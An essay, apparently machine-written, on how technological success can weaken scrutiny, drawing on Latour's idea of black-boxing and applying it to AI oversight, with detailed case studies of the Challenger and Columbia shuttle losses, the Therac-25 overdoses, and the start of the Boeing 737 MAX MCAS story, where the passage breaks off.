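# Black-boxing through success and the scrutiny of capable AI systems

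## What black-boxing through success means

Black-boxing is the social process by which people come to consider only a working technology's inputs and outputs. The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour, who supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, illustrates it in *Pandora's Hope* (1999) with an overhead projector. During a lecture, the speaker lays a sheet on the glass, an image appears on the wall, and nobody thinks about the projector. When it breaks down, repairers gather to adjust the lens and tighten the bulb, and everyone in the room remembers that the machine has parts, each with its own job and its own way of failing.

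Artificial intelligence raises the same issue. People come to trust AI systems because of their high test scores, their sales, and their track record, meaning the past use that people cite as evidence of how a system will behave. Any of these could weaken scrutiny, meaning any effort by users, developers, outside auditors or regulators to find out how a system works or where it fails. If scrutiny weakens while the system still contains a latent flaw, one that ordinary use has not yet exposed, then success has made the system more dangerous. But success could also increase scrutiny, since rivals, critics and governments have better reasons to examine a system that millions of people depend on.

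### From disputed machine to settled one

Latour defined "blackboxing" as "the way scientific and technical work is made invisible by its own success". Once a machine runs efficiently, or scientists settle a matter of fact, people need to attend only to what goes in and what comes out, and they stop noticing the internal complexity. He concluded that, paradoxically, the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque they become.

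In *Science in Action*, Latour (1987) traced the term "black box" to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms. Cyberneticians drew a box in their diagrams wherever a piece of machinery or a set of commands was too complex, and considered only its input and output. The later sociological use has its roots in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, an essay on how some actors in society grow so much larger than others. In it, Callon and Latour (1981) assumed no differences in scale in advance and treated scale as something actors build. *Networks*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, credits that paper with laying the basis of actor-network theory, which treats a person, a machine or a molecule as a shifting set of relations. On this view, a black box is a network of people and things that others have come to treat as one object.

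*Science in Action* opens with a computer that became a black box. In 1980 Tom West's team at Data General, a company in Massachusetts, was trying to debug a prototype called Eagle, which the company had not at first planned to build. The work was a year behind schedule, and West had chosen a new kind of chip that nobody was sure the supplier could deliver. Five years later the finished machine was running in the Paris office of John Whittaker, a visiting computer scientist at the Institut Pasteur, who used it to draw pictures of DNA. A maintenance man came every week for minor repairs, but Whittaker otherwise gave the computer little thought.

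*Pandora's Hope* divides the path between two such scenes into seven steps. At the first, the future components have nothing to do with one another. At the second, an obstacle forces one of them into a detour, and it enlists another to get round the obstacle. At the third, they form a new goal that neither had before. At the fourth, one element becomes an obligatory passage point, meaning that the others can reach their goals only through it. The elements align at the fifth step and become a black box at the sixth. At the seventh, which Latour called punctualization, other people treat the assembly as a single point in their plans. West's engineers, the untried chips and the marketing department's wishes were perhaps at the third or fourth step in 1980, and Whittaker met the result at the seventh. The sequence is reversible. A crisis can push an assembly back towards its separate parts, as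 the failed bulb does to the projector, and a repair closes it up again.

Facts go through the same process, and a settled fact can be wrong. While James Watson and Francis Crick were working out the structure of DNA, Watson copied the shapes of its bases from textbooks, which all agreed. Jerry Donohue, an American crystallographer and specialist in hydrogen bonds who happened to share their office, told him that the shapes were wrong and that organic chemists had for years favoured certain forms on flimsy grounds. Latour quotes Watson's admission that without Donohue he might still have been pursuing the wrong structure.

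### Opacity and secrecy

In AI, the phrase "black box" usually means something else. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, describe it as both a diagnosis that nobody knows how the system works and a political complaint that the public therefore cannot hold anyone to account. They trace its popularity to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who wrote of systems whose inputs and outputs we can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other.

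Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity in machine learning distinguishes several of these meanings: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, the lack of technical training that stops most people from reading code, and the mismatch between the mathematics of a model with very many variables and the way people reason. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites her on how often writers confuse difficulty of interpretation with deliberate concealment, then uses a meaning closer to Latour's. It treats black-boxing as a relation between people and the systems they rely on, so the same device can be a black box to one person and an open question to another. Its example comes from an ethnography of laboratory life by Latour and Steve Woolgar. Scientists would trust a mass spectrometer to turn samples into signals until a result was wildly unexpected, and then had to work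 out whether the machine or the theory was at fault. In this sense, people open the box when they stop taking its output for granted, whether or not they take the machine apart.

Opacity is the technical difficulty of understanding how a system produces its outputs, whether or not anyone tries. It can be almost absent where black-boxing is complete, as Geiger and colleagues showed. They examined machine-learning papers that classified Twitter posts, drawn from a pool of 494 preprints and a smaller sample from a database of peer-reviewed work. They recorded what each paper reported about who labelled its training examples, what instructions the labellers had, and whether several of them labelled the same item. On some of these points, "no information" was among the most common results. The missing answers would have been easy to understand and could have been given in a sentence or two, and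 readers could have asked for them. Similarly, anyone with the code could follow a program made of a few if-then rules, but an office that has relied on it for years may never look at the code, and its owner may refuse to let outsiders look.

Large neural networks show that the reverse is possible. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) concede that nobody can easily infer what a network does from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, but they reject the claim that AI models are black boxes. Each new model builds on the designs of earlier ones and often reuses whole components, and a research field studies how the resulting models work. Offert and Dhaliwal think the label does harm because critics who accept it examine only inputs and outputs, and arrive at folk theories that fit their experience but have little to do with the technology.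 They are nearly as critical of researchers who build explanation tools, who they say need the black-box story to justify their methods.

Scrutiny does not always require access to a system's internals, either. Longo and Kudina point to gig workers who developed tactics for gaming surge pricing without seeing Uber's algorithm. They conclude that neither code disclosure nor public understanding guarantees the other. That seems right for the politics of pricing, where workers experience the effects every day. It is less reassuring for a latent flaw, which by definition ordinary use has not revealed.

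### The certainty trough

People's doubt about a technology also depends on their relationship to it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew a curve he called the certainty trough, which plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their social distance from the production of knowledge about it. Those who produce the knowledge, such as the engineers who build and test a guidance system, are fairly uncertain because they know which measurements were unreliable and which assumptions were made. Uncertainty is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but only use the knowledge, such as a programme manager who receives an accuracy figure without learning how it was produced. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or back a rival technology.

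The curve is a sketch drawn from one unusual field, but it suggests how success could lower scrutiny without anyone changing their mind. As a technology spreads, most newcomers are users, who arrive after the arguments about it are over. Whittaker, for example, never saw the Eagle fail to run a program. Once people like him outnumber people like West, average confidence in the machine goes up, even if West's team doubts it as much as ever.

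People on the far side of the trough may react to a machine's success by examining it more closely. In 1980 Data General's main competitor, DEC, was selling many copies of its VAX computer, and West said he had been living in fear of it for a year. A friend let him into a building's basement at night, where he pulled out a VAX's printed circuit boards and studied them. As Latour tells the story, West came away reassured by how complex and expensive the machine was. The strong sales that gave West a reason to open up the VAX also let DEC's customers stop thinking about it, and they presumably never inspected it this way.

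### The case for closed boxes, and Winner's objection

Black-boxing is usually sensible. Whittaker wanted to compare nucleic acid sequences that biologists worldwide were producing. He was already unsure whether any program of his could handle millions of base pairs, and whether the institute would renew his fellowship. If he had also needed to re-establish the shape of DNA and debug the computer, he would have got nowhere. Latour was explicit that nobody in that office could or should reopen those two boxes. Geiger and colleagues likewise see nothing inherently wrong with black-boxing, and care more about who gets to be sceptical and who has to suspend disbelief.

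A clean track record is also evidence of reliability. Suppose a system has run *n* times without failing, and the runs are independent and alike. If the system's failure rate is *p*, the probability of this record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 1,000 clean runs a user can be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than about 3 runs per 1,000. If a failure would do little harm, the user can then reasonably check less. The assumption that the runs are alike is weak, because a new version, a new kind of user or an opponent looking for weak points can make future runs differ from past ones. The count also omits any failure that nobody noticed.

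The political theorist Langdon Winner criticized the sociologists on different grounds. In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), he complained that they had become skilled at explaining how technologies come about but had lost interest in what those technologies then do to people. He also objected that they studied the groups with a say in the design and overlooked those without one, and that they avoided taking a moral position. The complaint about overlooked groups matters a good deal for black-boxing, because the people who save time or money by relaxing their checks on a successful system may not be the people whom an undetected fault harms, and those harmed may have no standing to demand that anyone look again. An account of how a system won trust misses this if it ends when the controversy closed.

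### Latour's ideas applied to AI

In *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, Venturini (2023) found only one paper by Latour on AI, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers, and so had to guess what Latour would have thought of today's systems. In Venturini's reading, neural networks overtook the older kind of AI, in which experts wrote explicit rules, because their builders gave up transparency for effectiveness. He argues that generative AI at its best is the triumph of what Latour called "double click", technology that becomes invisible and inscrutable through its own efficiency. At its worst, it resembles an illusion Latour gave the same name, the belief that knowledge comes immediately and without effort.

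Black-boxing through success is different from technical opacity. Neural networks were hard to understand before they worked well, so success cannot have made them opaque, though it might change how much people mind. The difference also matters when something goes wrong. Repairers who open a projector find a lens and a bulb. When a language model gives a bad answer, there may be no part that anyone knows how to inspect, so even people who have stopped taking its output for granted may struggle to investigate further.

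Venturini also stresses how many people are inside the box. A chatbot depends on those who wrote the text it learned from, the workers on micro-task platforms who labelled data, the evaluators who judged its answers, and the engineers, managers and investors. Latour had similarly described the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov as one form of *homo sapiens* against another. Venturini infers that the danger comes from the advertising-driven industry in which AI is embedded. He dismisses the idea of machines breaking free of their makers, on the grounds that AI depends on people and so cannot escape them. That doesn't follow, because a system can depend on thousands of people and still behave in ways that none of them intended or noticed.

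### Four questions, and a problem with famous cases

Scrutiny of AI takes several forms, and success may not affect them all equally. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It can expose failures, but only from inputs and outputs, and a high score is also a common measure of success. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In an audit, a party that did not build the system examines it or its developer, and how deep the audit goes depends largely on the access the developer grants. Users also do some checking, for instance when they test a program an AI system has written before they rely on it.

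Whether the technology is a spacecraft, an accounting system or a chatbot, four questions help to establish whether success closed the box and whether that mattered:

- What counted as success?
- Whose scrutiny changed, and in which direction?
- What flaw lay hidden?
- Would the missing scrutiny have found it?

The last question, whether the dropped checks could have exposed the fault, is the hardest, and it is easy to skip when retelling a disaster. Donohue caught the textbook error because he knew about hydrogen bonds. A hundred careful readers without that knowledge would have missed it. If none of the checks people had dropped could have exposed a fault, dropping them did not cause the harm, however careless it looks afterwards.

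Even with good answers to all four questions, famous disasters cannot show how often success hides a flaw, because a case joins that group only when something goes wrong. Imagine 1,000 technologies that all won trust and that people then largely stopped examining. Suppose five contain a serious fault and all five have failed. Now suppose instead that 500 contain one and five have failed so far. A historian of disasters would describe the same five cases either way, and in each one trust grew, checks lapsed and catastrophe followed. The historian would also leave out the cases where success brought closer examination and somebody fixed the fault early.

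Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Investigators of an accident often find warnings that people had learned to live with, a pattern the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance. But programmes that never had an accident may have lived with just as many warnings. A close study of one disaster can still show that the mechanism exists and how it worked in that case. To estimate how often it operates, researchers would have to select successful systems without regard to how they later turned out, then find out how closely people were examining each one and what was wrong with it.

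## The Space Shuttle: successful flights read as proof of safety

NASA's space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger lifted off on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to the seals of one joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, and engineers had measured the damage.

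### A joint that opened under pressure

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each solid-fuel booster from four steel cases stacked end to end. At each joint, the rim of one case fitted into a groove in the next, and two thin rubber O-rings sealed the gap. Putty kept the burning gas away from the rubber. At ignition, the pressure would push on the putty, compress the air behind it and drive the primary O-ring into the gap. If the primary failed, the secondary would seal the joint.

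Thiokol expected the pressure of a firing motor to squeeze the joint tighter. In 1977 its engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times that pressure, and the joint opened instead, by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, recommended a redesign that October. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and Thiokol and Marshall were still arguing about its size when Challenger flew.

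In the summer of 1982, after further tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. That December it reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the vehicle. Programme rules required a backup, so NASA waived the requirement the following March. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the Commission that people in the programme had considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". Many managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

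### From anomaly to allowance

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings at all. Yet nobody raised the damage at the next Flight Readiness Review, the chain of meetings in which contractors certified their hardware and passed findings up to NASA headquarters.

Erosion became a formal topic after flight 41-B in February 1984, which damaged two rings. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held pressure. NASA approved the next flight based on this margin of about 5%. From then on, reviewers could compare each new case of erosion with an allowance, although the original design had allowed no erosion.

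Flight 51-C, in January 1985, was the coldest launch to that date, with its joints at 53°F. Gas got past the primary ring in two of the joints between cases, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the grease behind those rings as black as coal. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the leaks more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". For the top review, the 18-page briefing was reduced to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart justified the risk partly by redundancy, which NASA had officially stopped claiming two years earlier.

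Flight 51-B, that April, exceeded the allowance. The primary ring in one of the booster's nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Only the secondary ring, which also eroded, held the gas in. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights and again for Challenger. He attributed the failure to a pre-flight leak check that had used too little pressure, so that putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. Marshall raised the pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch.

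The leak check also blew holes in the putty, and engineers already believed that gas jets through such holes caused the erosion. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12% of flights at a test pressure of 50 pounds, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200, so the safety check was probably adding to the damage. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that they had known of the problem. NASA accepted more erosion in return for greater confidence that each ring was in place.

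In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind the allowance. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because it was designed to carry that load without cracking. He also found that Thiokol's erosion formula was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, with some points twice as high as the curve and others half as high. The next flight could therefore have produced twice the predicted erosion without anything unusual happening.

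### The evening before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah were alarmed, and that evening they held a telephone conference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience.

The Commission heard detailed testimony about what followed. Someone pointed out that flight 61-A had let gas past a ring at 75°F, which seemed to rule out cold as the explanation. Boisjoly answered that the soot on the cold flight had been far worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy recalled arguing, possibly only to those in the room at Kennedy, that Thiokol wanted to invent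 a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager present told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favour of launching. Lund later explained that the company was used to showing Marshall that it was ready to fly, but this time had somehow ended up trying to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

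Nobody could have proved beforehand that the seals would fail. The two boosters had six joints of this kind between them, and Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the six held on the day of the launch, so an engineer who predicted that all the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. Neither Mulloy nor his superior told the officials with final authority about the argument, and the Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to it.

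### What 24 clean flights could prove

For the 24 successful flights before Challenger was lost, the 3/*n* rule puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 12%, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives 11.7%. At that rate, the program would lose a shuttle once every eight or nine flights on average, but would still have about a 5% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

Counting joints instead of flights doesn't lower the bound for a launch. Six joints on each of 24 flights make 144 successes, which lower the bound to about 2.1% per joint. But every launch needs all six joints to hold, so the bound for a launch is still 11.7%.

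Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 flights without a loss had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right, and was almost certain if the managers were. The record favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely before the first flight should have given the managers' figure a 56% probability after the 24th. To support that figure with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for about 820 years. Anyone trying to prove extreme reliability by testing alone faces the same difficulty.

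Better evidence came from NASA's range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman left out early design errors and thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature rockets, or perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. These rates had to be doubled for the shuttle because it used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the count covered rockets without crews, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

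Estimates for the shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines varied almost as widely. NASA management again said 1 in 100,000, Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. This partly matches MacKenzie's certainty trough, since the managers who received the figures were by far the most confident. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engine's manufacturer, fit the pattern less well. They were closest to the hardware but said 1 in 10,000, though their company also had a commercial interest in the engine.

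Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is no evidence that the second will be safe. The comparison goes slightly too far, because a roulette player knows how many bullets are in the revolver, whereas nobody knew the shuttle's failure rate. The shuttle's 24 safe returns ruled out a very high failure rate, but they could not rule out a rate too high for any airline to accept.

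### Why the cold mattered

The formula assumes that future trials resemble past ones. Challenger's joints were at 31°F at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Only four earlier flights had launched with joints at 63°F or below, and four successful flights give an upper bound of 53% on the probability of failure. None had launched at 31°F, so the formula gives no bound for that temperature.

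Treating successful flights as proof of safety also means counting a flight with burned seals as a plain success. When the Commission reviewed the flight record, it found damage to the joints between cases on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. On the eve of the launch, participants had compared only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The link to temperature becomes visible when the undamaged flights, nearly all of them warm, are included.

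All four cold flights came after Marshall raised the leak-check pressure in these joints, but the higher pressure alone probably doesn't explain their damage. Of the 15 flights at that pressure, damage occurred on all four cold ones and on two of the 11 warmer ones, a pattern that would arise by chance about once in 90 times. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the dividing line of about 65°F was chosen after the accident. In the nozzle joints, damage was common on warm flights too, which helps explain why capable people missed the pattern.

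Thiokol also had more direct evidence. In early 1985 its engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate the opening joint. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. But the test did not settle the matter for the people on the call. It concerned how well a ring could follow the moving metal, and Mulloy cited two other tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. The rig used in those tests did not reproduce the joint.

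### Mistake or pressure

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled. She had expected to find misconduct, but *Theorizing disaster* (2004), her account of the research, describes how several apparent rule violations turned out to have followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed record of an extra review, and the constraint it waived existed to ensure that review rather than to stop flights.

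Vaughan found that the same steps recurred from launch to launch. Engineers noticed damage, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it and then redefined it as an acceptable risk. A successful flight followed and became a precedent for the next decision. She called this the normalization of deviance. Most of the analysis came from the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch. She attributed the pattern to the precedents themselves, a "culture of production" in which everyone took compromises between cost, schedule and safety for granted, and "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's layers strip out doubt as information moves upwards.

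The Commission had put more weight on schedule pressure. According to Vaughan's summary in *System Effects*, it found that NASA accelerated its launches without the resources to support them, and declared the shuttle operational after only four test flights. Feynman thought certification standards slipped, often through apparently logical arguments, so that flights could leave on time. Vaughan acknowledged the pressure. One booster manager told her he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints, because a sunken booster cost money and an eroded ring did not. But she pointed out that NASA often delayed launches, and that the booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had once obtained a two-month delay.

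Vaughan's account explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better than a story of managers silencing engineers, because for most of that time the engineers signed the assessments. It is less convincing about the final months. Vaughan reads the word "catastrophe" in a July 1985 memo by Boisjoly as a routine label for a class of failure. But in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which does not read like routine language. By October another Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, had opened a report on the seal task force with the word "HELP!" In December Russell asked for the erosion problem to be removed from the tracking list while the team was still trying to fix it, and he later told Rogers that he had been instructed to do so.

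The evidence about the night before the launch also conflicts. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Vaughan found that, of the 15 working engineers who took part, the Commission had called only the seven who opposed the launch and none who supported it. Both could be true if the supporters kept quiet or were elsewhere. Boisjoly complained after reading Vaughan's draft that she made "us sound like puppets".

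### Studied closely in Utah, closed at headquarters

Even as successful flights accumulated, Thiokol's engineers studied the O-rings more closely. Between 1981 and 1986 they photographed, measured, modelled and tested them more and more, and in August 1985 the company set up a task force. But success changed how much damage counted as a reason to stop flying. By the end the fault was no longer latent, because ordinary use had exposed it repeatedly.

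Latour's black-boxing fits the people higher up much better. Senior officials approved a booster that, as far as they could tell, worked. The chief of the astronaut office later called the joint "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup. Closer scrutiny would probably have found the fault, since it required only a graph of damage against temperature for every flight, and headquarters had received a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985.

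Feynman also found a clearer case of success weakening scrutiny in the shuttle's flight software, which did not fail. A separate group tested the software as a sceptical customer would, and had caught unexpected errors only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests as unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman objected that each new payload meant changing the code, and that even small changes could cause errors elsewhere.

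Normalization alone does not predict disaster. Vaughan found the phrase "acceptable risk" on assessments for components throughout the shuttle, and more than 700 parts had the same criticality rating as the booster joint. Feynman described the certification rules for the main engines loosening in much the same way. Cracked turbine blades, once treated as a failure, came to be treated as a maintenance issue, yet Challenger's main engines worked perfectly.

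### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Foam had also come off on earlier flights. A few days after the accident the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the same size and discounted it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

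The Columbia Accident Investigation Board systematically compared the two accidents and, according to Vaughan, found few differences in their organisational causes. Before both accidents, when a better flight followed a bad one, engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some unusually severe cases as unlikely to recur, and the rest became so common that they seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA halted flights over other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, when the danger was clear, but foam loss and O-ring erosion were ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

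The board also found that NASA had only partly carried out the safety reforms that followed Challenger. The new safety office lacked direct authority over safety staff at the space centres, who were still funded by the activities they were supposed to check. Vaughan relates in *NASA Revisited* that she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board's comparison does not independently confirm her theory.

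Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision partly by how it turned out even when luck decided the result, may have contributed to both accidents. A manager who approves a risky flight looks prudent once the crew returns safely. A lucky escape can therefore make a risk look smaller even when managers face no pressure from schedules or superiors.

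## Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX: trust inherited from earlier models

NASA's managers trusted the shuttle because of its own flights, but people may also trust a new machine because older ones worked. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that had been flying for half a century, crashed twice in under five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each case the designers relied on a predecessor's record after removing a safeguard that had helped produce that record.

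### Software without its interlocks

A medical linear accelerator treats tumours with a beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, the electrons go straight into the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tissue, the machine fires a beam about 100 times stronger into a target, which produces X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evens out the X-rays and absorbs much of their energy. In the Therac-25, the magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable. The stronger beam could kill the patient if it came on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

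Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, used lawsuits and regulators' files to trace how the machine developed from earlier models. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company, CGR. Both were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience, and both kept their hardware interlocks, which stop the beam when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the outset and used software for many of the interlocks' functions. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code and reusing Therac-20 routines for electron treatment. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

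AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that tests on a simulator and use in the field had already reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not examine the design before sale. It required only a notification showing that the product was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market.

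The Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. By the 3/*n* rule, that record rules out only overdose rates above about one patient in 170. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription was for electrons, and changed the letter to "e". The screen showed the settings as verified, and she turned on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", and she pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, in a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later.

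The error depended on timing. When the operator reached the bottom of the screen, the software started setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout, but one routine turned the check off after its first pass. If the operator then changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up, the routine that set the beam did not detect the change. A separate task detected it and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. Apparently nothing in the program compared the two settings.

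Three weeks later the same thing happened to a second Tyler patient, who also died. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation centre in Chicago, heard about the error and wondered whether his Therac-20 had it too. Its fuses and breakers had been tripping for as long as the centre had owned it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students arrived, then not at all for months. Borger found that the students were triggering the same software error by editing the screen in unusual ways. In the Therac-20, however, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the beam and prevented it from turning on when the error occurred.

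The Therac-20's good record therefore depended on both the software and the circuits, but AECL carried over only the software. In *The Therac-25*, a review of what had changed in 30 years, Leveson (2017) argues that engineers still assume heavily used software is safe to reuse, when its safety depends on what it controls. The Therac-20's record also looked much better than it was, because users treated the blown fuses as a nuisance and nobody logged them as software failures, much as NASA had counted flights with burned seals as successes.

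### Why the maker ruled out an overdose

AECL repeatedly answered reports of injuries by saying the Therac-25 could not have caused them. In June 1985, a hospital physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked whether the machine could fire electrons without scanning the beam. Engineers called back three days later and said it couldn't. In February 1986, the company sent a hospital in Yakima, Washington, two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and said there had apparently been no similar cases. By then, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, and AECL had modified its machines in response.

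Some of this happened because AECL had no mechanism for following up suspected accidents, as FDA investigators noted, and hospitals at the time had no duty to report them. But the engineers also had evidence that seemed to show the machine was not at fault. At Tyler, its display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. Two engineers spent a day trying to reproduce Malfunction 54 and failed. They suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use four days before the second overdose.

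Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, worked out how to reproduce the error with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. He needed some practice, because the error appeared only when someone edited quickly. The next day an AECL engineer reported that he could not reproduce it, and he succeeded only after Hager explained how fast he had to type. Operators gained that speed by entering hundreds of prescriptions without trouble, so experienced operators were more likely to trigger the fault and less likely to expect it.

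An earlier repair had also given staff false confidence. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it couldn't make the switch fail. It redesigned that part and told hospitals that its analysis indicated an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. The Yakima physicist later cited this figure to explain why staff had not suspected an overdose when their first patient developed burns. In January 1987 a second Yakima patient received an overdose through a different software error. The program skipped its turntable check whenever a counter read zero. The counter rose by one on each pass through a setup routine but could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes.

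More testing of the kind AECL did would probably not have found either error. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Reading the code might not have been enough either. After the accidents, a consultant inspected the routines for scanning and energy selection and found no faulty path, but the routines were too complex for the inspection to provide much confidence in them. The surest protection was a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer, because it didn't depend on anyone finding the errors. Both a Canadian regulator and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic asked for such a device in 1985. AECL announced one in February 1987, after the sixth accident.

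Inherited trust was only part of the cause. Leveson and Turner also blame poor documentation, weak software engineering and bad management, and they note that companies were dropping hardware interlocks partly to save money. But people outside AECL were complacent too. One Therac-25 operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. A medical physicist wrote that perhaps "we have been spoiled by this success", referring to the excellent record of accelerators in general.

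### A small function that grew

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure from Airbus, which was selling the A320neo, a rival with new engines. The MAX's new engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, the engines generated extra lift that tended to raise the nose and made the controls feel lighter than the rules allowed. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

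MCAS was originally meant for steep, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never make. It acted only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabilizer by no more than about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed help near a stall at low speed. Boeing dropped the g-force condition because such stalls can happen without high g-forces, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because control surfaces have less effect at low speed. After these changes, a high angle-of-attack reading alone could activate MCAS in ordinary manual flight with the flaps up. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

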